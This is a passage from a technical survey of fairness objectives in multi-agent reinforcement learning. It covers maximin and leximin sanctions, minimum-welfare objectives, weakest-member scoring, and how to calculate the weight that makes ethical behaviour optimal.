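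A critic can object that the group loses eighteen days to gain one, and that all four members are now two days from death, when three of them had been fairly safe. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that helping only the least contented "may not be politically realistic", since even the most progressive societies help their other citizens too. It suggests a function that plays a role similar to progressive taxation and means testing. One simple function of this kind adds up the square roots of everyone's well-being, so that a day counts for more when an agent has fewer of them. The change lowers that sum from about 9.5 to 5.7, so it is rejected.

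The count rule's output can also change abruptly. If the first agent starts with 2 days instead of 1, the change is from (2, 8, 8, 8) to (2, 2, 2, 2). The minimum stays the same, and the rule gives −1. If the first agent starts with 1.99 days, the rule gives +1. A difference of 0.01 days for one agent changes the full penalty to the full bonus, although the other three lose six days each in both cases. Leximin's ranking reverses in the same way, so someone who gives the worst-off strict priority may accept this in principle. It is harder to accept when the designer can't measure well-being that precisely.

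### Near-ties and tolerance

Ties are common in the berry world because all of Woodgate and colleagues' agents start with the same health, and their well-being then changes by whole days. A program that stores health as decimals can still miss a tie, because in ordinary computer arithmetic 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly higher than 0.3. Storing well-being in whole days avoids this.

Most other measures, such as battery charge or waiting time, vary continuously, so two agents will almost never have exactly the same value. The count is nearly always 1, and the second step adds nothing. To keep the count useful, a designer needs to set a tolerance, for instance treating values within five days of each other as equal.

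The reward then doesn't penalize losses of up to five days, even though they add up. An agent that starts with 20 days and loses one at each step reaches 0 after 20 steps without any single loss exceeding the tolerance.

A careless version does worse, because it can penalize help. Suppose the program counts all agents within five days of the current minimum, and the vector is (20, 26, 90). The count is 1. If someone raises the worst-off agent to 23, the change in the minimum is within the tolerance, but the agent at 26 now falls within five days of it. The count rises to 2, and the helper receives a penalty. Taking those three days away again brings a bonus. The program can avoid this by fixing the cut-off before the action, here at 25, and using it for both counts. It still would not penalize the slow slide from 20 to 0.

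It is better to round every value down to a multiple of five before applying the rule. The same slide then brings a penalty each time the agent crosses a boundary, at 19, 14, 9 and 4. The rule also still agrees with leximin if leximin uses the rounded numbers. The boundaries are arbitrary, though, so a fall from 20 to 19 brings a penalty but a larger fall from 19 to 15 does not.

Turn-taking also causes a problem with ties. In RAWL-E's published procedure, each agent's health falls on its own turn. Suppose Short and the third agent both have 20 days, and the program compares the vectors just before and just after each turn. Short moves first and drops to 19, which lowers the minimum. The third agent then drops to 19 too, which doesn't change the minimum but raises the count. The count rule penalises the third agent for this daily loss, whereas a rule that used only the minimum would give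 it 0. Rounding makes this problem rarer, and leaving the daily loss out of the comparison would remove it.

### Agents that die or leave

A program that drops dead agents from the vector can reward a death that raises the minimum. Adding the count makes this worse, because the program can then reward a death even when the minimum stays the same. Suppose one of the two agents at the bottom of (1, 1, 9) dies, leaving (1, 9). The minimum is still 1, so RAWL-E's sanction would be 0, but the count has fallen from 2 to 1, so the count rule gives a bonus for the death.

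PriENE drops dead agents from its vector, and many agents died in Woodgate and Ajmeri's experiments. Episodes could last 200 steps and ended early only when every agent had died, yet the average length was between 95 and 107 steps for every type of group. In groups that followed maximin alone, the agent with the fewest berries averaged 2.09, barely more than the 2.06 in groups of pure egoists. Bonuses for deaths may partly explain this. However, agents trained to reduce inequality used the same kind of vector and reached 3.23, so dropping the dead cannot be the whole explanation.

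Keeping dead agents in the vector as zeros removes the bonus, but the minimum then stays at zero. The count rule still penalizes further deaths. When (0, 45, 70, 90) becomes (0, 0, 70, 90), the count rises and F is −1. Until then, the second agent can fall from 45 days to 1 without penalty.

Agents learn from returns, so in principle they can learn to prevent a death before it happens. But discounting shrinks the penalty for a distant death. With an ethical weight of 0.4 and a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a death ten steps away lowers the return by only 0.14, less than the 0.3 a RAWL-E agent gives up when it throws a berry instead of eating it.

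A third option is to keep a dead agent at zero only for the comparison in which it dies. When (1, 45, 70, 90) becomes (0, 45, 70, 90), F is −1, and the next comparison starts from (45, 70, 90). No comparison includes the jump from 0 to 45, so no agent gets a bonus for it, and the survivors can still gain or lose by what they do to each other. Each comparison also covers a fixed set of agents, so the agreement with leximin holds. However, a death is penalized no more than the loss of a single day. RAWL-E's separate penalty of 1 for dying doesn't help, because it goes to the agent that dies. A designer would probably want to add a larger penalty for the agents that could have prevented the death.

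Agents that leave alive need similar treatment. If the program drops the poorest agent as soon as it leaves, the minimum rises, which gives the others a reason to drive that agent out. The program can instead keep the agent's last known well-being in the vector for that comparison and remove it afterwards. It can also leave newcomers out until the next comparison. Otherwise an agent that arrives with 3 days left would lower the minimum and bring a penalty on whoever acted at that moment, and the group could learn to keep poor newcomers away.

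## The case for optimising the worst-off agent's long-run outcome

The sanctions described so far are based on one action at a time, but some arrangements that look bad by that test are good over a longer period. Suppose the two agents who earn (1, 9) one day and (9, 1) the next share a single tool, and whoever has it that day earns the 9. If neither used the tool, each would earn 4 a day. Taking turns gives each agent 10 over two days, compared with 8 without the tool. A rule that selects the higher daily minimum would leave the tool unused, because 4 is more than 1, and both agents would be poorer.

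On this view, fairness is a property of whole histories, so the designer should apply the welfare function to the agents' returns. Fan and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that buys dessert for a household with different tastes. To be fair this week, it has to take into account who got their favourite in earlier weeks.

In symbols, the designer looks for

max over π of minᵢ Jᵢ(π)

where π is the joint policy of all the agents and Jᵢ(π) is the expected return of agent i under it. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* and *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) both define minimum welfare this way. *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) puts it at one end of a scale with a parameter α, where α = ∞ gives the minimum. (In terms of the power mean, α is 1 − p.)

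The argument works for quantities that add up over time, such as deliveries or berries eaten. It works less well for health, because an agent that starves one day gains nothing from a double share the next. Discounting also makes turn-taking slightly unequal. If two agents alternate receiving 1 indefinitely and the discount factor is 0.9, the agent that goes first has a return of 5.26 and the other has 4.74.

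### The minimum of expected returns and the expected minimum

When outcomes depend on chance, "the worst-off agent's return" can mean either the minimum of the agents' expected returns or the expected value of the minimum return. Suppose a fair coin flip decides which of two agents gets 10 and which gets 0. Each agent's expected return is 5, so the minimum expected return is 5. But one agent always ends with 0, so the expected minimum is 0.

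| Policy | Returns | Minimum of expected returns | Expected minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin for everything | (10, 0) or (0, 10) | 5 | 0 |
| Always favour agent 1 | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Share, and lose a little | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |

The expected minimum return is never higher than the lowest expected return of any agent. The two are equal only if the same agent is worst off, or tied for worst off, in every possible outcome.

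Both measures give awkward results for the coin flip. The minimum of expected returns ranks it above a policy that guarantees every agent 4, although the coin flip always leaves some agent with nothing. The expected minimum gives it the same score as a policy that always favours agent 1, though most people would call the coin flip fairer.

Fan and colleagues choose expected welfare because they don't want to call a policy fair when it is unfair in every episode. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* that expected welfare cannot ensure fairness and that the designer must instead optimise the welfare of the expected returns.

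However, their central theorem shows that their own method instead maximises the expected value of the welfare function at the end of an episode, which is Fan and colleagues' objective. The two objectives are the same if nothing is random, but can differ otherwise.

The choice between the minimum expected return and the expected minimum return depends mostly on what an episode represents. If the same two agents toss the coin a thousand times and keep their winnings, their luck nearly evens out, and the thousand tosses form one long history. If each episode is a whole life, the agent that lost the toss gets nothing from the episodes in which others win. The expected minimum therefore seems the better measure for agents that can die.

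### Why no fixed reward per step will do

Standard reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards for single steps, but the minimum of the agents' totals cannot be written as such a sum. For example, if each of two steps gives a reward of 1 to one of two agents, the minimum undiscounted total is 1 when each agent gets one reward and 0 when the same agent gets both.

Let x be a fixed reward for a step that benefits agent 1, and y for a step that benefits agent 2. If the rewards are to add up to the worse-off agent's total over two days, x + y has to be 1 when the agents take turns, while 2x and 2y both have to be 0 when one agent gets everything. This is impossible. Using different rewards on the two days doesn't help either. The two histories in which the agents take turns contain the same four daily rewards as the two in which one agent gets everything, so the rewards in each pair have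 the same sum. But the worse-off agent's totals add up to 2 for the first pair and 0 for the second.

To protect the worst-off user, a policy needs to take into account what each user has already received. In an example from Siddique and colleagues, an agent can give a reward of 1 to either of two users just before the end. If the totals so far are (10, 2), it should choose the second user, which raises the minimum to 3. If they are (2, 10), it should choose the first. The agent sees the same state in both cases, so a policy that ignores the totals gets one of them wrong.

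The repair is to let the agent observe the running totals, and to reward it at each step for the change in the welfare of those totals. With W for the welfare function and R for the vector of totals, the reward is

W(R after the step) − W(R before the step)

The intermediate welfare terms cancel when the rewards are summed over an episode, leaving the final welfare minus the initial welfare. If two agents take turns, their totals go from (0, 0) to (1, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1) and (2, 2). With welfare W defined as the minimum of the two totals, the rewards are 0, 1, 0 and 1, which sum to the final minimum of 2. The formula resembles a step-by-step sanction, but it compares totals since the start of the episode and accounts for the size of the change.

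Fan and colleagues use the past in another way. Their Welfare Q-Learning changes ordinary Q-learning, which keeps a single estimated return for each action, in two ways:

1. It stores a vector with one estimate for each user, and updates it towards the future that has the highest welfare.
2. When it acts, it adds the rewards that each user has already received to these estimates and picks the action with the highest welfare for the combined vector.

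They prove that the learning converges and that, unless a standard conjecture in computer science is false, no efficient method can come arbitrarily close to the best policy for the expected Nash product. The proof turns a known hard problem, dividing indivisible items among people, into a reinforcement learning task in which the items arrive one by one and the agent decides who gets each. The best policy for the Nash product of expected returns, by contrast, is easy to compute, because random choices can divide even indivisible items in expectation. For example, tossing a coin for a single item gives each of two users half an item in expectation.

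In two simulated environments, Welfare Q-Learning substantially outperformed the best fixed weighting of the users, the best mixture of policies that each serve one user, and a version of itself that ignored past rewards. The comparison used the Nash product, so the results are good evidence for tracking past rewards but only indirect evidence about the worst-off.

Siddique and colleagues do report minimum returns. Their welfare function, the generalised Gini function, sorts the agents' returns from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the largest weight. With weights of 0.5, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.1, returns of (2, 2, 5, 9) score 3.15. All the weights are positive, so a gain by any agent raises the score. The method starts with an agent that has already learned to maximise the total return, and leaves that agent unchanged. A second network, trained on recordings of the agent, estimates how much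 each action would add to welfare, and these estimates shift the agent's choices.

In one test, an agent harvests four kinds of crop, each representing a user. The table shows results for three standard training algorithms, with the total reward before the slash and the reward from the worst-off crop after it.

| Algorithm | Trained for the total | Shifted afterwards | Trained for welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
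| PPO | 700 / 0.01 | 804 / 0.03 | 483 / 52.12 |
| A2C | 600 / 0.01 | 695 / 0.02 | 614 / 0.00 |
| DQN | 530 / 0.09 | 639 / 0.22 | 619 / 0.05 |

Only one of the six attempts at fairness noticeably helped the worst-off crop. The right objective is not much use if training fails to find a policy that achieves it. The agents also earned a higher total after the shift than before it, which suggests that they hadn't learned to maximise the total very well. Results were better in a simulation of two endangered species, sea otters and the abalones they eat, where the shifted agents achieved the highest minimum populations of all the methods.

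### A learner against shifting weights

Another way round the problem is to treat the minimum as the lowest weighted average of the agents' returns that any choice of weights can give. For returns of (10, 2), an opponent who wants a low average puts all the weight on agent 2 and gets 2. Once the weights are fixed, the learner can use them to add up the agents' rewards at each step, so the problem is an ordinary one again.

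Optimising the worst-off agent's long-run outcome turns the search for a fair policy into a game. The learner picks a joint policy with a high weighted return, and an adversary then moves weight towards whichever agent is doing worst. Suppose the learner can choose between policy A, which gives two agents returns of 10 and 2, and policy B, which gives them 4 and 6.

1. With equal weights, A is worth 6 and B is worth 5, so the learner plays A.
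2. Agent 2 is doing worst, so the adversary moves weight from agent 1 to agent 2.
3. When agent 1's weight drops below 0.4, B becomes worth more, and the learner switches.
4. Now agent 1 is doing worst, and weight flows back to it until the learner returns to A.

If the adversary moves in small steps, the weight settles near 0.4 and the learner plays A about a fifth of the time. Both agents then average 5.2, which is better than the minimum of 4 from always playing B.

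*Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025) uses a similar game between a learner and a regulator, whose best reply is to put all its weight on the constraint the learner violates most. One side can jump like this if the other adjusts gradually. If both sides jumped in the example, the learner would alternate between A and B, and agent 2 would average only 4.

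Maximising the minimum of expected returns can favour a different policy from maximising the expected minimum. In this game, mixing policies across episodes gives the average of 5.2. Within an episode, the lowest return is 2 under A and 4 under B, so the mixture's expected minimum is 3.6, compared with 4 for always playing B.

*Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* asks how quickly a learner can find the fair policy when it doesn't know how the environment works. Before each episode, its algorithm looks at all the models of the environment that fit the data so far, picks the one that allows the highest welfare, and follows the best policy for that model. If the model was too rosy, the episode provides data to correct it. The total shortfall from the best policy over T episodes grows no faster than about

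H²S√(AT)

where H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. The average shortfall per episode therefore shrinks like 1/√T, so halving it takes about four times as many episodes.

The number of agents does not appear in this formula. For the Nash product, the paper proves that the shortfall must grow exponentially with the number of agents. Part of this difference arises because the two objectives are on different scales. With four agents and returns of up to 10, the product can reach 10,000, while the minimum cannot exceed 10. The difference is therefore a weaker argument for the minimum than it first appears.

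With neural networks, a policy gradient method can optimise the welfare of the expected returns more directly. It changes the network in small steps along the gradient, which is the direction that raises the objective. By the chain rule, this gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of each agent's expected return, and the weights are the derivatives of the welfare function. When welfare is the minimum expected return, the worst-off agent has weight 1 and everyone else has weight 0, the same weights the adversary would choose.

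*Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues, 2020) presents a policy-gradient method that works with any welfare function that has a derivative, or a usable substitute where the derivative doesn't exist, as with the minimum when agents tie. They want a welfare function to capture both efficiency, meaning that no agent should go without needlessly, and equity, so they give the network a separate part for each. Their experiments indicate that both parts matter and that the method can do much better than earlier ones on both efficiency and equity. The method can train agents together and then let them act separately, or train them separately from the start.

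### Paying the whole group by its weakest member

Schossau, Shirmohammadi and Hintze (2025), in *Incentivising cooperation by judging a group's performance by its weakest member*, avoid most of this machinery. Four agents collect food on a grid, and each receives a score equal to the smallest amount any of them collected. The paper compares this rule with giving every agent the average amount or the highest amount.

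Agents can hand food to each other. Suppose they have collected (3, 6, 6, 7) and an agent with 6 gives one item to the agent with 3. The minimum rises from 3 to 4, and everybody's score rises with it. The gift wouldn't change anyone's score under the average rule, because the total is the same.

They tested the rules with two kinds of training and repeated each experiment 40 times. A genetic algorithm, which copies the better agents with small random changes, ran for 50,000 generations on a 16 by 16 grid. Each group contained either four copies of one agent or four agents picked at random. Q-learning ran for 10,000 rounds on an 8 by 8 grid, with either one policy shared by all four agents or a separate policy for each.

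With identical copies or a single policy, groups scored by the minimum divided food more evenly than groups scored by the average and collected about as much, with no statistically significant difference in the amount. In groups scored by the highest amount, one agent took most of the food. In another task, where agents had to cross an intersection, scoring by the minimum again gave a more even distribution and also led to better group performance.

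That is encouraging, since the weakest-member rule seems to have produced equality without much loss. But finding no significant difference does not establish that there is none. The abstract also says that the fair groups did better than agents with purely selfish strategies, yet none of the three rules rewards an agent only for the food it gets itself. The experiments therefore support the minimum over other shared scores, but they don't show how it compares with ordinary individual rewards.

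The rule also replaces each agent's base reward instead of adding to it. This works when all the agents have the same task, but four agents with different jobs would need another way to learn those jobs.

### Caring about whoever comes next

In Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' *Be Considerate*, an agent finishes its own task before others start theirs, and what it leaves behind affects them. The worst-off version of their reward works like this:

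1. While the agent is working, it receives α₁ times its base reward.
2. When it finishes, the program looks up each later agent's expected return from the state that the agent leaves behind.
3. It multiplies each of these expected returns by a caring coefficient αᵢ and takes the lowest result.
4. It discounts this number by one step and adds it to the final reward.

The agent thus gets the whole ethical term at the end, and the running totals of the previous sections are unnecessary.

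Applying the coefficients inside the minimum can select the wrong agent when returns are positive. Suppose two later agents have expected returns of 4 and 5, and the acting agent's coefficients for them are 2 and 1. The products are 8 and 5, so the minimum selects the second agent, even though the first is worse off and the acting agent cares more about it. With negative returns, a higher coefficient makes an agent more likely to be selected, as it should, and the experiments mostly use negative rewards such as −1 per step. A single coefficient outside the minimum would avoid the problem.

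In the main experiment, two agents must each build a box in a workshop that has only one key. An agent with no concern for the other takes the key when it leaves. With a small coefficient on that concern, it puts the key back before leaving, and with a large one it also brings extra materials to the workshop for the next agent.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues report exact scores for a variant in which both agents work at the same time. If one agent acts selfishly, it scores −24 and the other scores −123. If it returns the key, it scores −25 and the other scores −33. Returning the key lowers its own score by 1 and raises the other's by 90, so the agent does this as soon as the coefficient exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. Above a coefficient of 1, it lets the other agent use the key first, which gives it −33 and the other −25.

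These results show that a little concern for another agent can prevent a lot of harm. They don't test the effect of using the minimum, because with only one other agent the minimum and the average are the same. The closest example is an illustration with several agents who want to play with a doll. An agent that cares about the average leaves the doll close to most of the others, while one that cares about the worst case leaves it where the longest walk is as short as possible.

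Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The acting agent needs estimates of everyone's future returns, and the paper doesn't explain where realistic estimates would come from. The other agents follow fixed policies and don't learn. If the others' prospects are bad, the acting agent may prefer never to finish, because it receives the penalty only when it finishes. The paper proves that this cannot happen if there is no discounting, every step gives the agent a negative reward, and some policy is certain to finish.

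### What averages hide

Even the expected minimum is an average over episodes, so it can hide episodes in which an agent ends up with nothing. For example, a group whose minimum is 5 in every episode has the same expected minimum as a group whose minimum is 0 in one episode out of ten and about 5.6 in the rest.

Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, measured how much this can matter. They trained single agents in Craftax, a survival game where killing harmless animals is an easy way to get food. One agent was allowed one killing per episode, and its game score stopped counting once it went over. They trained it by keeping running totals and rewarding the change at each step, as described above. A second agent had to average half a killing per episode, with a penalty that rose or fell until it did.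 A third received a fixed penalty for each killing. They compared versions of the three with similar game scores, over about 2,400 episodes each.

| Agent | Mean game score | Episodes with any killing | Episodes with more than one | Mean killings in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for each episode | 34.2 | 56% | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Budget on average | 34.3 | 48% | 1.3% | 1.14 |
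| Fixed penalty | 35.3 | 76% | 13.8% | 2.20 |

When Singh and colleagues plotted average score against average killings, all the methods lay on the same curve. The methods differed in their bad episodes, and the difference was larger in a second test that limited how much wood an agent could cut. The agent with a budget for each episode exceeded it by more than one unit in 10% of episodes, compared with 55% for the agent with an average budget. To check whether the running totals alone explained the result, the researchers gave the same information to an agent with a fixed penalty, and its bad episodes stayed about as bad as before.

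Still, the agent with the average budget killed in fewer episodes and at a slightly lower overall rate (0.0016 killings per step, compared with 0.0017). Singh and colleagues rightly argue that good conduct in one episode does not undo harm in another, but this doesn't explain why two killings in one episode are worse than one killing in each of two episodes. If every animal counts the same, the agent with the average budget did slightly better.

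The argument is stronger for worst-off agents, because two losses for one agent are different from one loss each for two agents. The average minimum alone does not distinguish these cases, and reporting the worst tenth of episodes as well would take little extra work. The evidence so far is limited to one game, with three training runs for each setting and no groups of agents.

### Information, speed and delay

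Optimising a long-run objective takes more information than applying a step-by-step sanction, because it requires knowing every agent's return. Usually a central program collects the rewards and sends out the result, but agents can sometimes manage without one. *Near-Optimal Privacy-Preserving Learning for Max-Min Fair Multi-Agent Bandits* (2023) studies agents that repeatedly choose among options with unknown payoffs and interfere with each other if two pick the same one. They learn the assignment that is best for the worst-off agent without sharing any rewards or preferences, and coordinate only through these collisions. However, this problem is much easier than foraging because a bandit problem has no states, so an agent's actions don't change what is possible later.

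Under central control, the number of combined moves to compare also grows quickly as agents are added. Schossau and colleagues' single policy had to compare 256 combinations for four agents with four moves each, and with eight agents there would be 65,536. Separate policies avoid this, but in the same experiments they collected less food than the single policy under all three rules.

Running totals make learning slower too, because the agent has to learn what to do for each combination of totals. If each of four agents can have collected anything from 0 to 50 items, there are almost seven million combinations for every position on the grid. A neural network can generalise across them, but it still has more to learn. Training with a discount factor below 1 adds an error unless the program also discounts the totals. Singh and colleagues found that this shifted the game score by up to 3 or 4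 points.

The delay in reward may be the most serious problem for turn-taking. When ten agents take turns, the minimum of their totals rises only once per round, after the last agent's turn. The first nine turns bring no reward, and the agents have to learn that those turns made the final reward possible.

Counting the agents at the minimum would help here. The score would be m − c/n, where m is the lowest running total, c is the number of agents at that total, and n is the number of agents. Each of the ten turns in a round would then raise one agent above the old minimum and immediately earn 0.1, and a full round would still earn 1.

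## The case for adding the two rewards, and how the weight is set

The agent still has its own task to do, so it needs both a task reward, r, and an ethical reward, F. The simplest way to combine them is to add them, with a weight w on the ethical reward, so that the agent maximises a single number, r′ = r + w × F.

*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2023) explains that the expected return from a weighted sum of rewards equals the weighted sum of the separate expected returns. Standard learning algorithms therefore work on the sum and keep whatever guarantees they had. The paper also argues that other people may bring their own agents into a shared environment and choose how those agents learn. The designer can't make these people use an algorithm that puts ethics first, but can change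 the rewards that the environment gives.

A sum also lets an agent accept a small harm for a large gain. If F counts the days the worst-off agent gains or loses and w is 1, an action that earns a reward of 5 is worth taking if the worst-off agent loses one day, but not if it loses six. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, describes a case where this flexibility seems right. A delivery robot sees someone in the water who can't get out alone but isn't drowning. It can go straight to the person or take a slightly longer route past the delivery address. Dargasz suggests the detour is probably permissible, and with a moderate weight the robot would take it.

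However, maximising a weighted sum can't produce every compromise. Suppose three policies give an agent base and ethical returns of (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). The selfish policy scores highest when the weight on the ethical return is below 1, and the selfless one scores highest when it is above 1. At exactly 1 these two tie at 10 and the compromise scores 8, so no weight makes (4, 4) the best choice. Choosing between the two extremes by coin toss in each episode would give (5, 5) on average, but one of the two returns would be 0 in every episode.

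### Setting the weight by hand

RAWL-E's sanction ξ is a weight that Woodgate and colleagues set by hand, at 0.4. Tall earns 0.8 for eating a berry and 0.5 + ξ for a throw that raises the minimum. If only the next reward matters, throwing wins when

0.5 + ξ > 0.8, so ξ > 0.3.

If Tall also loses ξ for eating when it could have helped, throwing wins when

0.5 + ξ > 0.8 − ξ, so ξ > 0.15.

The penalty for a missed chance halves the threshold because ξ now counts twice, as a reward for helping and as a penalty for not helping. A ξ of 0.4 is enough in both cases.

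But Tall learns from returns, so later rewards matter too. Let D be the discounted reward that Tall can expect later if it eats now, minus what it can expect later if it throws. The two thresholds become 0.3 + D and (0.3 + D) / 2.

D can be large. In the berry world, a new berry grows only when an agent eats one. If Tall eats the berry, a replacement appears at once, but if Short catches it and keeps it in its bag, nothing grows. Suppose Tall would have found and eaten the replacement ten steps later, for a reward of 1.6. At a discount factor of 0.9 per step, that reward is worth 0.56 now, and the thresholds rise to 0.86 and 0.43. A ξ of 0.4 is then too small under either rule.

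D can also be negative. If the thrown berry keeps Short alive, and Short throws one back ten steps later for Tall to eat, D is −0.28. The thresholds fall to about 0.02 and 0.01, so Tall has a reason to share almost without any sanction. (Later rewards also include later sanctions, so D itself changes with ξ. The designer can't simply read off the answer.)

Even a sufficient weight may give only a weak incentive. Suppose Tall has two berries and will throw one and eat the other, so only the order is undecided. With the sanction for changes in the minimum, throwing first is better than eating first by 0.1 × (ξ − 0.3), which is 0.01 at ξ = 0.4. A neural network's estimates can easily be wrong by more than that, so Tall may eat first, and Short may not be able to wait.

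### Calculating the smallest weight that works

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues replace the guess with a calculation that they call ethical embedding. The single-agent form, which some of them had published earlier, works like this:

1. The designer keeps the two rewards separate, so that every policy has a base return and an ethical return.
2. Among the policies with the highest ethical return, the program picks the one with the highest base return. This is the reference policy.
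3. For every other policy that could be best at some weight, the program finds the weight at which the reference policy catches up. This is the base return that the reference policy gives up, divided by the ethical return that it gains.
4. The largest of these numbers is the threshold. Any weight above it makes the reference policy optimal.

Here is an example with three policies for Tall.

| Policy | Base return | Ethical return | Total at w = 0.5 | Total at w = 0.9 | Total at w = 1.1 |
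|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 10 | 0 | **10** | 10 | 10 |
| Share some berries | 7 | 4 | 9 | **10.6** | 11.4 |
| Share whenever it helps | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10.4 | **11.6** |

The reference policy overtakes complete selfishness at a weight of 5/6, or about 0.83, but overtakes partial sharing only at a weight of 1. A designer who compared it only with selfishness would therefore choose too small a weight.

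The ethical reward consists of penalties for violating requirements and rewards for praiseworthy actions. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues call a policy ethical only if it does as well as possible on both, so an agent can't make up for breaking a rule by doing more good deeds. The calculation takes both parts as given, and if either is wrong, the agent learns the wrong behaviour just as reliably. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues recommend that an ethics expert oversee the design in any real application.

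Because the reference policy has the highest possible ethical return, the calculated weight makes the agent act as if ethics came first, even though the reward is still a sum. This removes the flexibility that made a sum attractive. In Dargasz's example, the agent trained with a calculated weight went straight to the person in the water instead of taking the detour.

### When several agents learn at once

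With several agents, the best policy for one may depend on what the others do. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues therefore look for an ethical equilibrium, in which every agent follows an ethical policy given the policies of the others. They aim for one where each agent also earns as much base reward as it can without becoming less ethical.

They find this equilibrium one agent at a time. The program fixes the other agents' behaviour, computes the agent's best ethical policy, and repeats this for everyone. It then fixes the others at these ethical policies and calculates the weight that each agent needs. The largest of these becomes the weight for the whole group. (Separate weights would work as well, but Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues think it unfair to pay some agents more than others for behaving ethically.)

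They prove that a large enough weight exists if every agent has an ethical policy that is best whatever the others do. With such a weight, behaving ethically is a dominant strategy, so each agent can learn it without predicting what the others will do. Finding the weight by fixing the others at their ethical policies also requires that an agent need the strongest incentive when the others already behave ethically. This is plausible when a few helpers are enough. If someone is drowning in a shallow pond and one rescuer will do, each person is most tempted to walk on when others are willing to go in.

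An ethical term based on the minimum doesn't fit these conditions well. Suppose Short and the third agent both have 20 days left. Under RAWL-E's sanction, Tall's throw to Short earns no bonus unless someone also feeds the third agent. Whether Tall should throw therefore depends on what the others do, so the proof may not apply.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tested the method in the Ethical Gathering Game, where two agents collect apples on a 4-by-3 grid. Each needs ten apples to survive, and if both reach for the same apple, the stronger agent gets it. They can also donate apples to a shared box or take them from it. The base reward is +1 for gathering an apple, −1 for donating one, and −1 for every step with fewer than ten apples. The ethical reward is 0.7 for donating a surplus apple while the box has room, and −1 for taking from the box when the agent already has enough.

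In the version where the box holds five apples, the weaker agent needed a weight of 2.6 and the stronger one 1.6, so both received 2.6. The table shows averages from 50 test runs per version.

| Box capacity | Weight | Runs in which both survive | Weaker agent's apples | Stronger agent's apples | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ethical reward | 0 | 40% | 8.5 | 34.5 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 100% | 15.5 | 27.5 | 0.28 |
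| 5 | 2.6 | 100% | 15.1 | 21.4 | 0.18 |
| 15 | 1.9 | 100% | 12.4 | 14.6 | 0.08 |

(This Gini index includes a correction for small groups, which doubles it for two agents.)

The survival figures are a clear success, but the other columns are more mixed. As the box grows, inequality falls, but the weaker agent ends up with fewer apples because a larger box takes longer to fill and the apples in it belong to nobody. All three versions are equally good if well-being means surviving, but the most equal version is the worst for the worst-off agent if well-being means the number of apples.

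The calculated weights also show how much later rewards matter. If only the next reward counted, donating would be the better choice whenever 0.7w > 1, or w > 1.43. All the calculated weights are higher, probably in part because donating takes a step the agent could have used to move toward the next apple.

### Five agents without a guarantee

The exact method compares policies over every possible state, which is only practical in tiny environments. *Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) extended it to five agents on a 16 by 32 grid. Each agent sees only a 9 by 9 area, and only two of the five are good at gathering. The agents learn with neural networks, which may not find the best policy, so the method no longer guarantees ethical behaviour.

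The approximate method gets its reference policy by training the agents with a deliberately large weight, here 10. It then trains them with a weight of 0 and finds the point where each agent's total would be the same under both sets of policies. One of the strong gatherers had a base return of −164.65 and an ethical return of 15.33 in the ethical group, compared with −125.33 and −0.28 in the selfish group. The totals are equal when

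−164.65 + 15.33w = −125.33 − 0.28w,

which gives a weight of about 2.5. No other agent needed more. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues added a small margin and trained the agents again at 2.6. All five survived in 100% of the test runs, up from 0% in the selfish group, and nobody took an apple from the box without needing it in 1,000 runs.

The calculation compares a group where everyone is ethical with a group where everyone is selfish. An equilibrium requires a different comparison, between an agent that stays ethical and one that turns selfish while the others stay ethical. Retraining the agents tests whether the weight works anyway, and in this case it did. But 2.6 was the first positive weight tried after the reference run, so a smaller one might also have worked.

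The group wanted the smallest weight for three reasons: extra rewards may cost money when the agents are deployed, a designer should interfere as little as possible, and very large rewards can destabilise a neural network until the agents ignore their own tasks.

Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, in *Designing ethical environments using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, search for the smallest weight more directly. They start with a range of 0 to 10 and train the agents at the midpoint. If the group's ethical return comes close enough to the reference policy's, they continue with the lower half of the range, and otherwise with the upper half. Six rounds of training narrowed the weight to between 2.34 and 2.5 in a group where two of the five agents were strong gatherers, and to between 1.56 and 1.72 where four were. They chose the upper end each time. A weight of 5 reduced the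 base return and hardly improved the ethical return.

This search depends on every training run. If the agents happen to learn badly at a weight that is large enough, the search moves to larger weights and never returns.

The test for "close enough" also leaves out the worst-off agent's return. In the group with one weak gatherer, that agent's base return fell from −7.93 under the reference policy to −18.10 in the finished environment. The agents still passed because the test adds up all the agents' ethical returns, and the strong gatherers donated about as much as before. All five agents survived in 98% of the runs, so the weak agent probably just spent longer below the survival threshold. A designer who wants to protect the worst-off agent should check its return as well.

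### A weight for one state or for all of them

A weight that works from the start of an episode may fail later. Dargasz tested this with a single agent that has to deliver a package across a bridge. The agent gets an ethical penalty for pushing a person off the bridge and an ethical reward for rescuing someone who has fallen into the water. The single-agent calculation gave a necessary weight of 0.53 when Dargasz applied it to the start state alone, and 3.56 when the agent had to behave ethically from every state. The highest weight was needed in a state where the agent had almost delivered the package and had to turn back for a rescue.

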